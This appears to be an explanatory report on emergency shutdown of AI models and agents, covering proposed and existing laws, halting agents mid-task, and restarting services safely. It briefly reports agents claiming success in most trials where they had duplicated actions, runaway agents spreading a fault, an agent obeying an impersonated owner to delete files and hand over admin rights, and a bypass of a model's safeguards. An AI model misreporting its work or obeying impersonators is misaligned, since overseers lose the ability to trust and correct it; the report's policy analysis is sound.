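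The maximum fine for violating the emergency provisions is $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company just above the revenue threshold would owe about a year's AI revenue after 25 days. The bill has no penalty for stopping too much, so a company unsure which accounts an order covered would have good reason to stop them all.

The order has no expiry date, and the draft sets no conditions for resuming service. A company could repair the fault and still have no right to restart. India's rule is better on this point because emergency orders lapse after 24 hours unless they are confirmed.

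Supporters mainly argue that the power should exist. Lieu says the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models, and objects that it had to use an export law against Anthropic. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can stop their agents will win more customers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, calls the bill a good step but wants more done about superintelligent AI.

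The announcement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. This is weak evidence of support for emergency orders, because someone may want every company to have that capability and still worry about who else could order its use.

The bill would provide the statutory process that Anthropic asked for during the Fable dispute. It would do less for transparency, which the company also wanted. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but would not have to publish it or give the company the evidence.

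Perez objects instead that the bill covers the company operating the model but not the owners of the computing hardware or the power supply, and that it doesn't specify the order in which to apply its measures. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required some operators of computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown too, and would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

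### Two British amendments

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add an AI kill switch to a cyber security bill. ControlAI worked with him on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and 11 other MPs from several parties supported it.

The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) could give a minister the power to shut down AI systems or whole data centres. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister could act before a catastrophe happened, which is earlier than the American bill would allow.

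Some of the safeguards are also stronger. The minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to practise receiving a shutdown order safely. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. An operator could go to the High Court if officials closed its site or switched off its systems because they believed it was breaking these rules. The court could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

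But Sobel's clause sets no expiry date either, and it doesn't require the minister to consider a data centre's other customers. It counts large-scale disruption to essential services as a catastrophe, and closing a large data centre could itself cause such disruption.

Sobel argues that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. In Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on threats within its borders. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomes emergency powers but argues that they solve only half the problem because dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over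 British infrastructure. The Fable order supports his argument, since a decision in Washington cut off users in Britain. He proposes buying more British technology, which would also help his company.

The government did not endorse Sobel's proposal. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it among the clauses that MPs debated on 16 June. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, which suggests that MPs had not added Sobel's clause to the bill. He called the powers a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

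The government's amendments in the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would instead let a minister tell providers of essential services to stop using a particular supplier's products if those products created a risk to national security. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. The minister would normally have to consult the service provider and the supplier, give reasons and publish a notice, but could skip or limit these steps for national security.

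This power could presumably cover an AI model. It would be narrower than Sobel's, because the model could keep running for everyone else. But it would first stop the agents in hospitals and power companies, which a whitelist would keep running. That makes sense if an agent threatens the hospital it works for. If the danger is to other people, the halt would do little to stop similar agents elsewhere, and the hospital's patients would suffer for it.

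Clement-Jones also proposed letting companies appeal to a tribunal against penalties and against findings that they had broken such orders. The tribunal could replace the minister's decision with its own instead of only checking whether it was lawful. That would make the minister more accountable for penalties, but companies couldn't use the appeal to challenge the original order to stop.

### Powers already in force

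Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, which lower the proportion, but seven of the other 27 is still few. Only three of the seven apply to a running AI system rather than to a service or a licence to use it: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's law on AI.

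The EU requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or equivalent, but no public authority may press it. A business using such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and can give it up to 15 working days to comply. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to a product with a lasting defect than to a fault that spreads in an hour.

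Korea's law looks faster. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Two agencies could also give conflicting instructions, and the power wouldn't cover AI agents that were only losing people's money.

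Vietnam most clearly divides responsibility for halting a system between companies and the authorities. Since March 2026, developers and providers have had to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. This lets companies act first without leaving the decision entirely to them. Like the American bill, though, these rules apply only after an incident and don't specify who may authorise a restart.

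### Dividing the power

No single candidate is good at everything, so Perez proposes splitting the job between companies and a public agency. Companies would have to maintain a way to stop agents at each point the companies control. The agency could order companies, including cloud companies and the services that connect agents to their tools, to use it when serious harm was imminent. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short time unless the agency showed again that the order was necessary. Affected parties would get a quick review. The proposal fills most of the gaps in the American bill.

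For the fault that doubles every ten minutes, an automatic rule could slow the agents in the first few minutes while the provider tried to isolate the faulty ones. If that failed, the provider could halt its model for, say, an hour under a plan agreed in advance. Only a public official could extend the halt or apply it to other providers. A second official could review the halt within a few hours, and a court could hear complaints later. The provider would also need legal protection for an honest mistake in the first hour, or it might wait for an official to take responsibility.

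The people who notice a problem don't need the power to stop everything. Railways learned this with passenger alarms, which one British train company recorded being deliberately misused 219 times in 2018. On modern trains, an alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Reports also have to reach someone who can act. Customers knew about the Optus failure hours before the company did, but nobody with the power to act was listening to them. An agent service could give hospitals and shops an emergency line to its engineers, along with a switch for their own agents.

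Each person who can order a halt is another person an attacker can impersonate. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The stop mechanism therefore has to verify who is giving the command without relying on the agent's judgement. A provider's night staff need the same kind of check when a caller claims to be from the government and gives them 90 minutes to take a model offline.

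## Stopping agents in the middle of a task

In June 2026, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take two models offline. Many agents could have wrapped up their work in that time if someone had decided beforehand what they should finish and what they should drop. An immediate stop can leave a task half done, so the harm it does depends heavily on when it happens.

Suppose the shop's agent is arranging the owner's visit to a coffee fair. By 11:40 am it has paid $400 for a flight and reserved a hotel room with free cancellation until 6 pm. It has also told a supplier that it will answer an offer by noon, and asked another company's agent to search for a rental van. Then the model provider halts service. This leaves four orphaned commitments, which are obligations or half-finished transactions that nobody is attending to. A stop at 11:00 am, before the agent had bought anything, or at 1 pm, after everything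 was settled, would have done almost no harm.

| What the agent did | What the stop leaves | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for a flight | A ticket for a trip that nobody is arranging | The shop, unless the airline gives refunds |
| Reserved a hotel room | An empty room, and a charge if nobody cancels by 6 pm | The shop, or the hotel if it can't collect the charge |
| Promised an answer by noon | Coffee that the supplier has set aside | The supplier, if it turned away another buyer, and the shop, if it wanted the price |
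| Delegated a search | A second agent still working, with nobody to read its results | The shop, if it pays for the search |

The hotel and the supplier may not know about the halt. An estimate that includes only the losses of the agents' owners would leave out what those businesses lose.

### What keeps going after the stop

The van search may well continue. Agents often reach their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol and pass tasks to each other through one called A2A. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancelling a task under either standard is only a request. In their example, an operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, withdraws the agent's login token and sees the agent's program exit. But a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the agent, and a program there can still turn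 a reservation into a purchase.

They propose withdrawing the permission behind the whole task and having every service that could still act on it put up a "fence" that rejects anything relying on the old permission. In their tests, an action the agent had already scheduled went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the permission. The fences rejected it in both runs that added them. The tests involved no real providers, so they support the logic of the method but don't show that airlines and hotels would adopt it.

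The van-search agent might also be working for a clinic. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing agents' permissions, warns that stopping everything downstream of one agent can stop shared helpers like this one, while stopping only the agents in one organisation leaves helpers in other organisations running. It would instead cut the link between the shop and the helper, so that the helper loses its permission to act for the shop but can keep working for the clinic.

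Stopping an agent also requires care with its own program. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a complete stop means that the program starts no new actions or requests to the model and withdraws any open request for approval. If a request stayed open, the owner could approve a payment an hour after the agent had stopped.

### Finishing a step and saving the rest

The gentlest way to stop is to accept no new tasks but let each agent finish its current step, much as the order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX let planes already in the air land. The shop's program would wait for the reply to any payment request it had sent, record the result and then stop. A step usually takes seconds, while a whole task can take days, so the stop order has to make clear whether agents may finish the step or the task. It also needs a time limit, because waiting gives a faulty agent longer to do harm.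 With the fault that doubles the number of runaways every ten minutes, a five-minute wait would raise that number from 500 to about 700.

Saving progress lets someone else continue the task. After each step, the program records what it requested, what came back and what remains to do. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to pay an invoice and send the receipt. If it stops after paying, its replacement should treat the payment as done and send only the receipt. A replacement that started over from the original instruction could pay the invoice twice.

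The saved record has to be stored somewhere the halt doesn't reach, and it can go out of date. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user's instructions changed partway through, and found that even capable agents often kept acting on old assumptions. An agent that resumes after a day's halt has a similar problem, because prices and available rooms may have changed.

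Agents often do damage when they pick up a half-finished task. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) replayed recorded runs, mostly in a simulated shop, in which an agent's code had failed after some of its actions had taken effect. The agent's attempt to recover did harm in 30 of 143 cases, or about 25% after weighting for how they chose the sample. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. Others emptied a cart that the user had filled earlier or ordered the wrong product. The agent did not repair the harm by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases.

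One small model accounted for over half the cases, but the rate among the other models was no lower. A bigger reason for doubt is that these interruptions were coding errors rather than halts, and some of the wrong orders may have been ordinary planning mistakes.

### Preventing a second payment

Saved progress can't show whether a payment went through if the result never arrived. The record might show only that the program requested a $400 payment at 11:39. The usual remedy is a unique request number, called an idempotency key, which the program saves before sending the request. If the program has to repeat the request, it sends the same number, and the payment company returns the original result instead of charging the card again.

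*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 trials of agents using simulated services, including billing and email, that failed in various ways. When an action had taken effect but the confirmation was lost, six leading models repeated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and the models created a duplicate in 56% of cases. A sudden halt could leave many requests in transit.

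Waiting before the check helps only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Li proves that without such a limit, no method based on checking alone can avoid duplicates. In trials with delays of up to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour got the task exactly right 84% of the time and took about 50 simulated minutes on average. Attaching request numbers automatically got it right 94% of the time and took a minute and a half. Across a wider set of faults, letting every service accept request numbers cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Asking the agents afterwards would have helped little, because they reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had duplicated something.

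The agent's program, not the model, should assign the number and keep it. In Li's trials with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original number led to a duplicate. But in a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a model rewriting its own code gave the same operation a new number each time, and the numbers made no detectable difference to the harm. The pilot covered only 17 cases and one model, but the failure is easy to avoid.

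A service may also delete old request numbers before a long halt ends. And the numbers don't stop two agents from each buying the one item that the owner wanted, because each purchase has its own number. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a shared record in which one agent reserves the right to buy, so the other can't. The shop would need something like this if it started a replacement agent while the old one's order was still in a queue.

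### Booking everything or nothing

The owner might want both the flight and the hotel, or neither. Databases often handle this with a two-phase commit. A coordinator, here the shop's agent, first asks the airline and the hotel whether they can complete their parts. A company that answers yes sets the seat or room aside and can no longer back out. If both say yes, the coordinator tells them to go ahead. If either says no, it tells both to cancel.

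Suppose somebody halts the coordinator after the airline has said yes but before the airline hears the decision. The airline can't sell the seat to another passenger, because the coordinator may already have told the hotel to go ahead. It can't issue the ticket either, because the hotel may have said no. If the airline asks the hotel and learns that the hotel also said yes and is waiting, both are stuck until the coordinator returns or somebody reads its saved decision. Halting 1,000 agents at this point could tie up 1,000 seats and 1,000 rooms at companies not named in the order.

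A time limit would release the holds. The airline could hold the seat for 30 minutes and then sell it if nobody had paid, without reaching the agent. But in a two-hour halt, the hold on the room could expire after the shop had paid for the flight. When service returned, thousands of agents might try to renew their holds at once and overload the booking systems, as happened with AWS's server leases in October 2025.

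In a saga, the program splits the task into steps that take effect immediately instead of being held until the end. It pairs each step with a compensating action that undoes it, such as cancelling a flight. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The program would then cancel the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

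Their system, RAC, logs every action an agent takes. If an action fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and if neither works, undoes the earlier steps. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so the right response was to cancel the other two. Using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in two of three attempts. An earlier saga system, *SagaLLM* (2025), did it once, after Perera and colleagues repaired it so it would run, and ordinary agents never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three times. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but none of them reliably completed the simple task of cancelling two flights.

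Undoing work can also become excessive. In a test without a spending limit, SagaLLM kept revising its plan for a job it couldn't complete and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. An authority that ordered every halted agent to undo its work might cause more disruption than the halt.

The undo program also has to work without the agent. *SagaLLM* saves each step's inputs and outputs partly for this reason. RAC can get the right compensating action from a tool's description, but uses a language model to find one if the description doesn't include it. If that model belongs to the halted provider, the program may be unable to identify the compensating action.

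Some actions cannot be undone. RAC treats a tool without a known compensating action as having no side effects, which would be wrong for the agent's message to the supplier. A compensating action also cannot take back confidential information once an agent has sent it out. Even a successful cancellation may cost money, for example if the airline keeps $80 of the $400.

Few developers explain how they handle any of this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents and other materials about agents and found that only two clearly described recovery or rollback, though developers may have procedures they haven't published. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from supporting. It adds that when agents' actions overlap, undoing one agent's work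 may require coordination with the others.

### Leaving things in a safe state

This problem is more dangerous in chemical plants. Cutting the power to a reactor can cause an explosion or a toxic release, because the running process may be controlling its heat and pressure. Perez explains that operators therefore shut a plant down in a set order, backed by automatic systems that in many plants move to a safe position if they lose power. They aim for a safe state, in which people can leave the stopped system alone without causing further harm. Under American law, a court order to clear a dangerous workplace can't exclude the people needed to shut it down safely. A halt on agents needs a similar exception for the program that checks payments and cancels bookings.

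A stopped system can seem safe when it still depends on something that is running. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* reports that the engineer set hand brakes on five locomotives and two other cars, but tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on. The test therefore didn't reveal that the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. Without the air brakes, the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, possibly as many as 26.

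The air brakes relied on a compressor in the one locomotive that was still running. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. They put the fire out, but with the compressor off, air began to leak from the brakes. The cars' automatic brakes should have come on when the pressure dropped, but the leak, at about 1 pound per square inch a minute, was too slow to trigger them. Just before 1 am, the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

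Stopping an agent can cause the same kind of harm as stopping that compressor. If an agent renews a hotel hold every hour, stopping it loses the room. If it watches a vaccine refrigerator and calls a technician when the temperature rises, stopping it could spoil the vaccines long after the halt seemed to go smoothly. Before stopping an agent, the operator needs to know what depends on it continuing to act. A practice stop should also switch off everything that a real one would, or it could give the same false reassurance as the brake test. The EU's AI Act requires a stop function that leaves the system in a safe state but, as Perez notes, it doesn't define a safe state.

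### Who has to honour the agent's deals

Stopping an agent doesn't usually cancel what its owner owes. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe the airline anything. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract for the parties that use them even if no person has reviewed the terms. If the shop let its agent buy the ticket, the shop is bound by the purchase. It probably also owes the hotel's charge if nobody cancels the room in time.

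The promise to answer by noon is weaker. In English and American law, a promise usually isn't a binding contract if the other side has given nothing in return, so the supplier would probably have to absorb the cost of holding the coffee. If the shop had paid a deposit to keep the offer open, it could lose the deposit.

Withdrawing an agent's authority affects only future deals. Even then, the owner may be bound by a new deal if the other side reasonably believed the agent still had authority, which is a good reason to tell the hotel and the supplier that the agent has stopped. Courts have yet to settle how these rules apply to AI.

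*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the parties agree in advance on the consequences of revoking an agent's authority. Revocation would cancel the agent's credentials and those of its helpers, and the revocation document would specify how to treat its earlier acts and anything it attempted afterwards. Where a full stop would be too disruptive, the owner could narrow the agent's authority instead. Such an agreement could work well between a shop and its regular wholesalers, but it wouldn't bind a hotel that had never signed it.

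If a government ordered the halt, a contract that covers official orders might excuse the shop for being late. Without such a clause, the excuse would probably fail, since the owner could still have phoned the supplier. The shop might also be unable to recover its losses from the model provider, which in the UK may be immune if it was following a financial regulator's direction.

It is also unclear who has to clean up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. That could be the business using the agent, the platform or both, so each might wait for the other. The stop order should name one of them as responsible.

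### A stop order for the shop's agent

For the stop at 11:40, the order could specify the following:

| Instruction | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | New purchases, messages and delegated tasks, open approval requests, and the helper's permission to act for the shop | 11:40 am |
| Finish | The current step, and a check on the flight payment using its request number | 11:45 am |
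| Hand to a person | The supplier's offer, with its terms and a phone number, and any payment whose result is still unknown | 11:50 am |
| Undo | The hotel reservation, if the owner hasn't confirmed the trip | 5 pm |

The order leaves the flight alone because the owner may still want to go, and cancelling it could cost money. Cancelling the hotel can wait until 5 pm because it is free until 6. An agent that could do serious damage in a single step shouldn't get the five minutes to finish.

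An ordinary program running outside the halted service could do most of this, then report each item as closed, still open or unknown. Zhu and Wang insist on the unknown category so that nobody mistakes a missing reply for a successful stop. Victorian railways had a similar rule: a driver who ran over a warning detonator and saw no further signal had to treat the absence as a danger signal.

The handovers could be the bottleneck. If a halt left 10,000 agents with one urgent item each, and each item took a person five minutes, the work would take more than 800 hours of staff time. The program should therefore sort the items by deadline, so that somebody calls the supplier before noon and the hotel in the afternoon.

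## Restarting after a halt

Once staff have called the hotel and the supplier, someone has to restart the stopped agents. Switching everything on at once could bring the service down again, because every customer would return at the same moment, before the machines are ready. Grid operators face the same problem after a total blackout, as they did in April 2025 across nearly all of Spain and Portugal.

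### Restoring a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. When the whole grid is down, operators must restore it without outside power, which is called a black start. They begin with plants that can start without the grid, usually hydroelectric stations or combustion turbines, according to *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026). A hydroelectric station may need only a battery or a small diesel generator to open its gates, and then the water turns the turbine.

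The self-starting plant sends power along a line to start a larger plant. Together they supply an island, a small grid separate from the rest. Operators connect customers to the island in small blocks, because generation has to match demand at every moment. Each new block slows the generators and lowers the frequency of the current, which is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe. If the frequency falls too far, safety equipment disconnects customers again.

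A block also uses more power than usual at first, because heaters, fridges and motors that normally run at different times all start together. This initial demand can be several times the normal level (*Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids*, 2025).

Operators then join the stable islands. They first synchronise them by adjusting the generators until the currents on both sides have the same frequency and rise and fall together, because joining islands that are out of step can damage the generators. A bigger island is steadier, so it can take on customers in larger blocks.

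On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain made power plants disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants. The official investigation found no single cause, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a page from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The main recovery steps, in Spanish time, come from ENTSO-E (2025).

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 pm | Spain and Portugal lose power |
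| 12:44 pm | The first line from France is live again |
| 1:04 pm | The link to Morocco is live again |
| By about 1:30 pm | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 4:11 pm and 5:26 pm | Portugal's two self-starting plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 6:36 pm | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 12:22 am | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
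| About 4:00 am | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

Operators began by restoring power in very small steps. The first Spanish customers to get power back, at 1:07 pm, used 31 megawatts, according to a report for the Spanish government. That was about an eighth of 1% of mainland Spain's demand before the blackout. Portuguese operators at first reconnected customers in steps of about 5 megawatts (INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*). Spain took ten or eleven hours to restore half of its demand, and about eight more to restore nearly all the rest.

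The island in southern Spain lost its supply from Morocco at 2:34 pm and had to start again, but the northern islands didn't because they were separate. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that black starts also failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, which then needed power from their neighbours. Phone systems at power plants and local distribution companies broke down, and operators couldn't see or control much of the solar power reconnecting to their fragile islands. The investigators recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and communications that can run for at least 24 hours without public networks.

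AI agents that restart themselves as soon as they find a working model could cause the same trouble as those solar panels, because they would come back while the operator was still adding other agents in careful steps.

### Empty caches and repeated requests

A computing service has a cold start when it restarts without its cached data, connections and working state. A cache keeps recent answers so that the service doesn't have to look them up or work them out again. If a cache normally answers 95% of requests, the database behind it handles the other 5%. When the cache is empty, the database has to handle every request, which is 20 times its usual load.

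Agents can make restarting harder. At each step, an agent typically sends the model a long history of its task, and some providers briefly keep a processed copy to save work on the next step. After a long halt those copies are gone, so every agent's first request takes more computation than usual.

On 4 October 2021, a mistaken command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another, and the company had to manage a cold start. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, explained the next day that a checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. With the data centres disconnected, the servers that direct people to Facebook couldn't reach them and withdrew from the internet. Engineers also lost many of their internal tools, and some had to travel to the data centres, where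 strict physical security slowed them down.

After repairing the network, Facebook's engineers restored services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have endangered the electrical equipment and the caches. The company had never practised losing its entire network, but it had practised taking whole regions offline and bringing them back, so the engineers knew how to manage the rising load, and the services returned without another general collapse.

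A less careful restart can leave a service stuck. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a metastable failure as a temporary failure whose effects persist after the original cause has gone. Its main example is a retry storm, in which programs resend requests that weren't answered in time, and the repeated requests keep the service too busy to answer any in time.

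*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives an example of a service that can handle about 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief fault delays the answers, every program resends its request, and the load rises to 560. That load is still too high after the fault ends, so the answers stay late and the programs keep retrying. The operator could break the loop by cutting new requests to below 150 a second, which would let the service catch up even if each one arrived twice. Once answers arrived on time, the retries would stop and the operator could return to 280.

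The paper also summarises a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. These failures were all investigated in detail, so they may not be typical of outages.

Failures can also persist without retries. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) sets out the usual classification, in which the original shock either adds work or reduces capacity, and the loop that sustains the failure also does one or the other. An empty cache, for example, can keep capacity low. If the database behind it is so overloaded that programs give up before it answers, the answers may never reach the cache, which then stays empty.

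Random waits that grow longer after each failed attempt would protect a reopening payment network, and they help here too, but agents also need to vary the timing of their first attempt. If 100,000 agents each pick a random moment in the next ten minutes, the service gets about 167 requests a second instead of 100,000 in the same second. Letting only one layer of software retry also helps, because one request can become 27 when an agent's program, the software library it uses and the provider's gateway each make up to three attempts.

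The provider can't rely on every customer to follow these rules, so it also has to limit how much work it accepts, as AWS's engineers did in October 2025. It can fill its caches before reopening, admit customers in stages, and immediately refuse excess requests, telling those customers when to try again. Refusing a request immediately takes much less work than answering it after the customer has given up.

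### Clearing the backlog

Even a stable service can remain behind for days. If work keeps arriving at the normal rate during a 6-hour halt, six hours' worth is waiting when service returns. With capacity 10% above normal demand, the service can do each hour's new work plus a tenth of an hour's backlog. Clearing the queue therefore takes 60 hours:

Time to clear = hours of work waiting ÷ (capacity − demand)

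Capacity and demand are multiples of normal demand here, so the calculation is 6 ÷ (1.1 − 1.0).

| Change | Work waiting | Capacity | Demand | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | 1.1 | 1.0 | 60 hours |
| Discard half the waiting tasks | 3 hours | 1.1 | 1.0 | 30 hours |
| Add capacity | 6 hours | 1.5 | 1.0 | 12 hours |
| Do both | 3 hours | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6 hours |
| Demand stays 5% above normal | 6 hours | 1.1 | 1.05 | 120 hours |

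If demand stayed 10% above normal, perhaps because customers were checking what had happened to their old tasks, the queue would never clear.

Extra capacity speeds up recovery so much because only spare capacity works on the backlog. Going from 1.1 to 1.5 times normal demand increases total capacity by about 36% but clears the queue five times as fast. A provider that normally uses 80% of its capacity would need 24 hours to recover from the same halt, while one that uses 90% would need 54. If demand falls to half its normal level at night, a provider with a capacity of 1.1 would clear 4.8 hours' worth of work in eight night hours.

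The order in which the service handles tasks determines who waits. If it takes them in the order they arrived, a task submitted just as service returns waits almost five and a half hours. For that customer, it is as if the halt had lasted nearly twice as long. Taking new tasks first avoids this, but some of the old ones could then wait until the end of the 60 hours. Sorting tasks by deadline is better than either, if the service knows the deadlines.

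Discarding old tasks also prevents harm, because instructions can become dangerous while queued. If the shop's owner phoned in the coffee order during the halt, the agent's queued order would double it, and request numbers wouldn't catch the duplicate. An old instruction to sell shares or unlock a building could do much more damage.

The queue may also contain the original fault. Suppose runaway agents had been spreading it through messages, and after the restart ten of those queued messages each turn another agent into a runaway. At the earlier doubling rate, there would be 500 runaways again in under an hour.

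Each task should have an expiry time from the start. After a halt, the agent's program can drop the expired tasks, tell whoever sent them, and recheck prices and permissions for the rest. A person should approve anything irreversible. The program can't drop every late task, because a late wage payment, for example, is still owed.

### Who decides that it is safe to restart

None of the AI rules that Perez surveyed fully sets out when a stopped system may resume. Aviation regulators have a clearer procedure, and they used it after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

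The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to return to service on 18 November 2020, after specifying the corrections. The new flight-control software had to compare two sensors, act only once each time the readings triggered it, and leave the pilots able to overcome it. Airlines had to install the software, change some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers. They also had to give their pilots new training, including simulator sessions. The FAA inspected and approved each aircraft that Boeing had built during the grounding, a job it had previously shared with the company.

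Boeing was a poor judge of when the 737 MAX should fly again because the grounding was costing it billions of dollars. It repeatedly predicted that the aircraft would return sooner than it did, and in December 2019 the head of the FAA told Boeing's chief executive that the schedule was unrealistic. The FAA wasn't fully independent either, because it had originally certified the aircraft, but other regulators did their own reviews. Europe's regulator approved the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

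An authority that halts AI agents could follow the same procedure in much less than 20 months. Its order could name the fault, the expected correction, the test the correction has to pass and the person who will check the result. The provider would propose the restart, somebody who doesn't profit from it would run the test, and the official who ordered the halt would decide. Fable 5 returned in a roughly similar way, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the known bypass. The test has to be one a provider can pass, so it can't require proof that an AI model will never fail again, which nobody can give.

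Unaffected agents shouldn't have to wait for the fix. Airlines kept flying older 737s throughout the 737 MAX grounding because those aircraft didn't have the faulty software. Agents that run on a different model or a different company's software could also return early if engineers know the fault is elsewhere.

### A restart sequence for agents

A large provider could restart in six steps. The percentages and times below are illustrative.

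| Step | What starts | When to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign-in, logs, payment records and the off switch | Staff can stop a test agent |
| 2 | Caches, and a program that sorts the old tasks without running them | Expired and suspicious tasks are out of the queue |
| 3 | A random 1% of agents, with spending caps and only new tasks | An hour passes without the original fault |
| 4 | Agents that do urgent work | Answers arrive on time |
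| 5 | Other agents, in blocks of 10% | The load settles after each block |
| 6 | The remaining old tasks, and then normal spending limits | The queue has cleared |

The services in the first step need to work without anything that is still off, as self-starting power plants do in a black start. Urgent work comes after the trial because a failed repair could do more harm in a hospital than in a shop. People would have to keep doing the urgent work by hand for another hour. If they can't, the provider could restart the agents for that work first, with a person approving each action.

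The trial can fail to show that a repair was only partial. In the earlier example, 500 of a million agents were runaways, so a random 1% would contain five on average. If the repair did nothing, the trial would have less than a 1% chance of including no runaways. But if the repair fixed 450 of them, the trial would have about a 61% chance of missing the other 50. The first block of 10% would almost certainly include some, so staff need to watch for the original fault just as closely during the later steps.

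Several signs should make the provider pause the restart:

- Repeated requests make up a growing share of traffic
- The queue stops shrinking
- Answers get slower after a new block and don't recover
- The original fault returns, or duplicate payments appear
- Staff lose the logs or the off switch

The right response depends on which sign appears. If retries are overloading the service, the provider may have to remove some agents, not just stop adding more, as in the example where new requests had to fall from 280 a second to below 150. If the original fault returns, the provider should stop the affected block and any others with the same faulty repair. If staff can no longer see the agents or stop them in the usual way, they should stop them all through a backup route, such as withdrawing the agents' credentials. Keeping the blocks separate, like the islands in Spain, makes a failure in one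 less likely to spread to the others.

The 737 MAX needed a smaller second halt. In April 2021, Boeing found an electrical problem in some recently built aircraft, and airlines took about 100 of them out of service while the rest kept flying. The halt could be limited because Boeing knew which aircraft might have the problem. A provider would need similar records of which agents returned in each block and which version of the repair each had.
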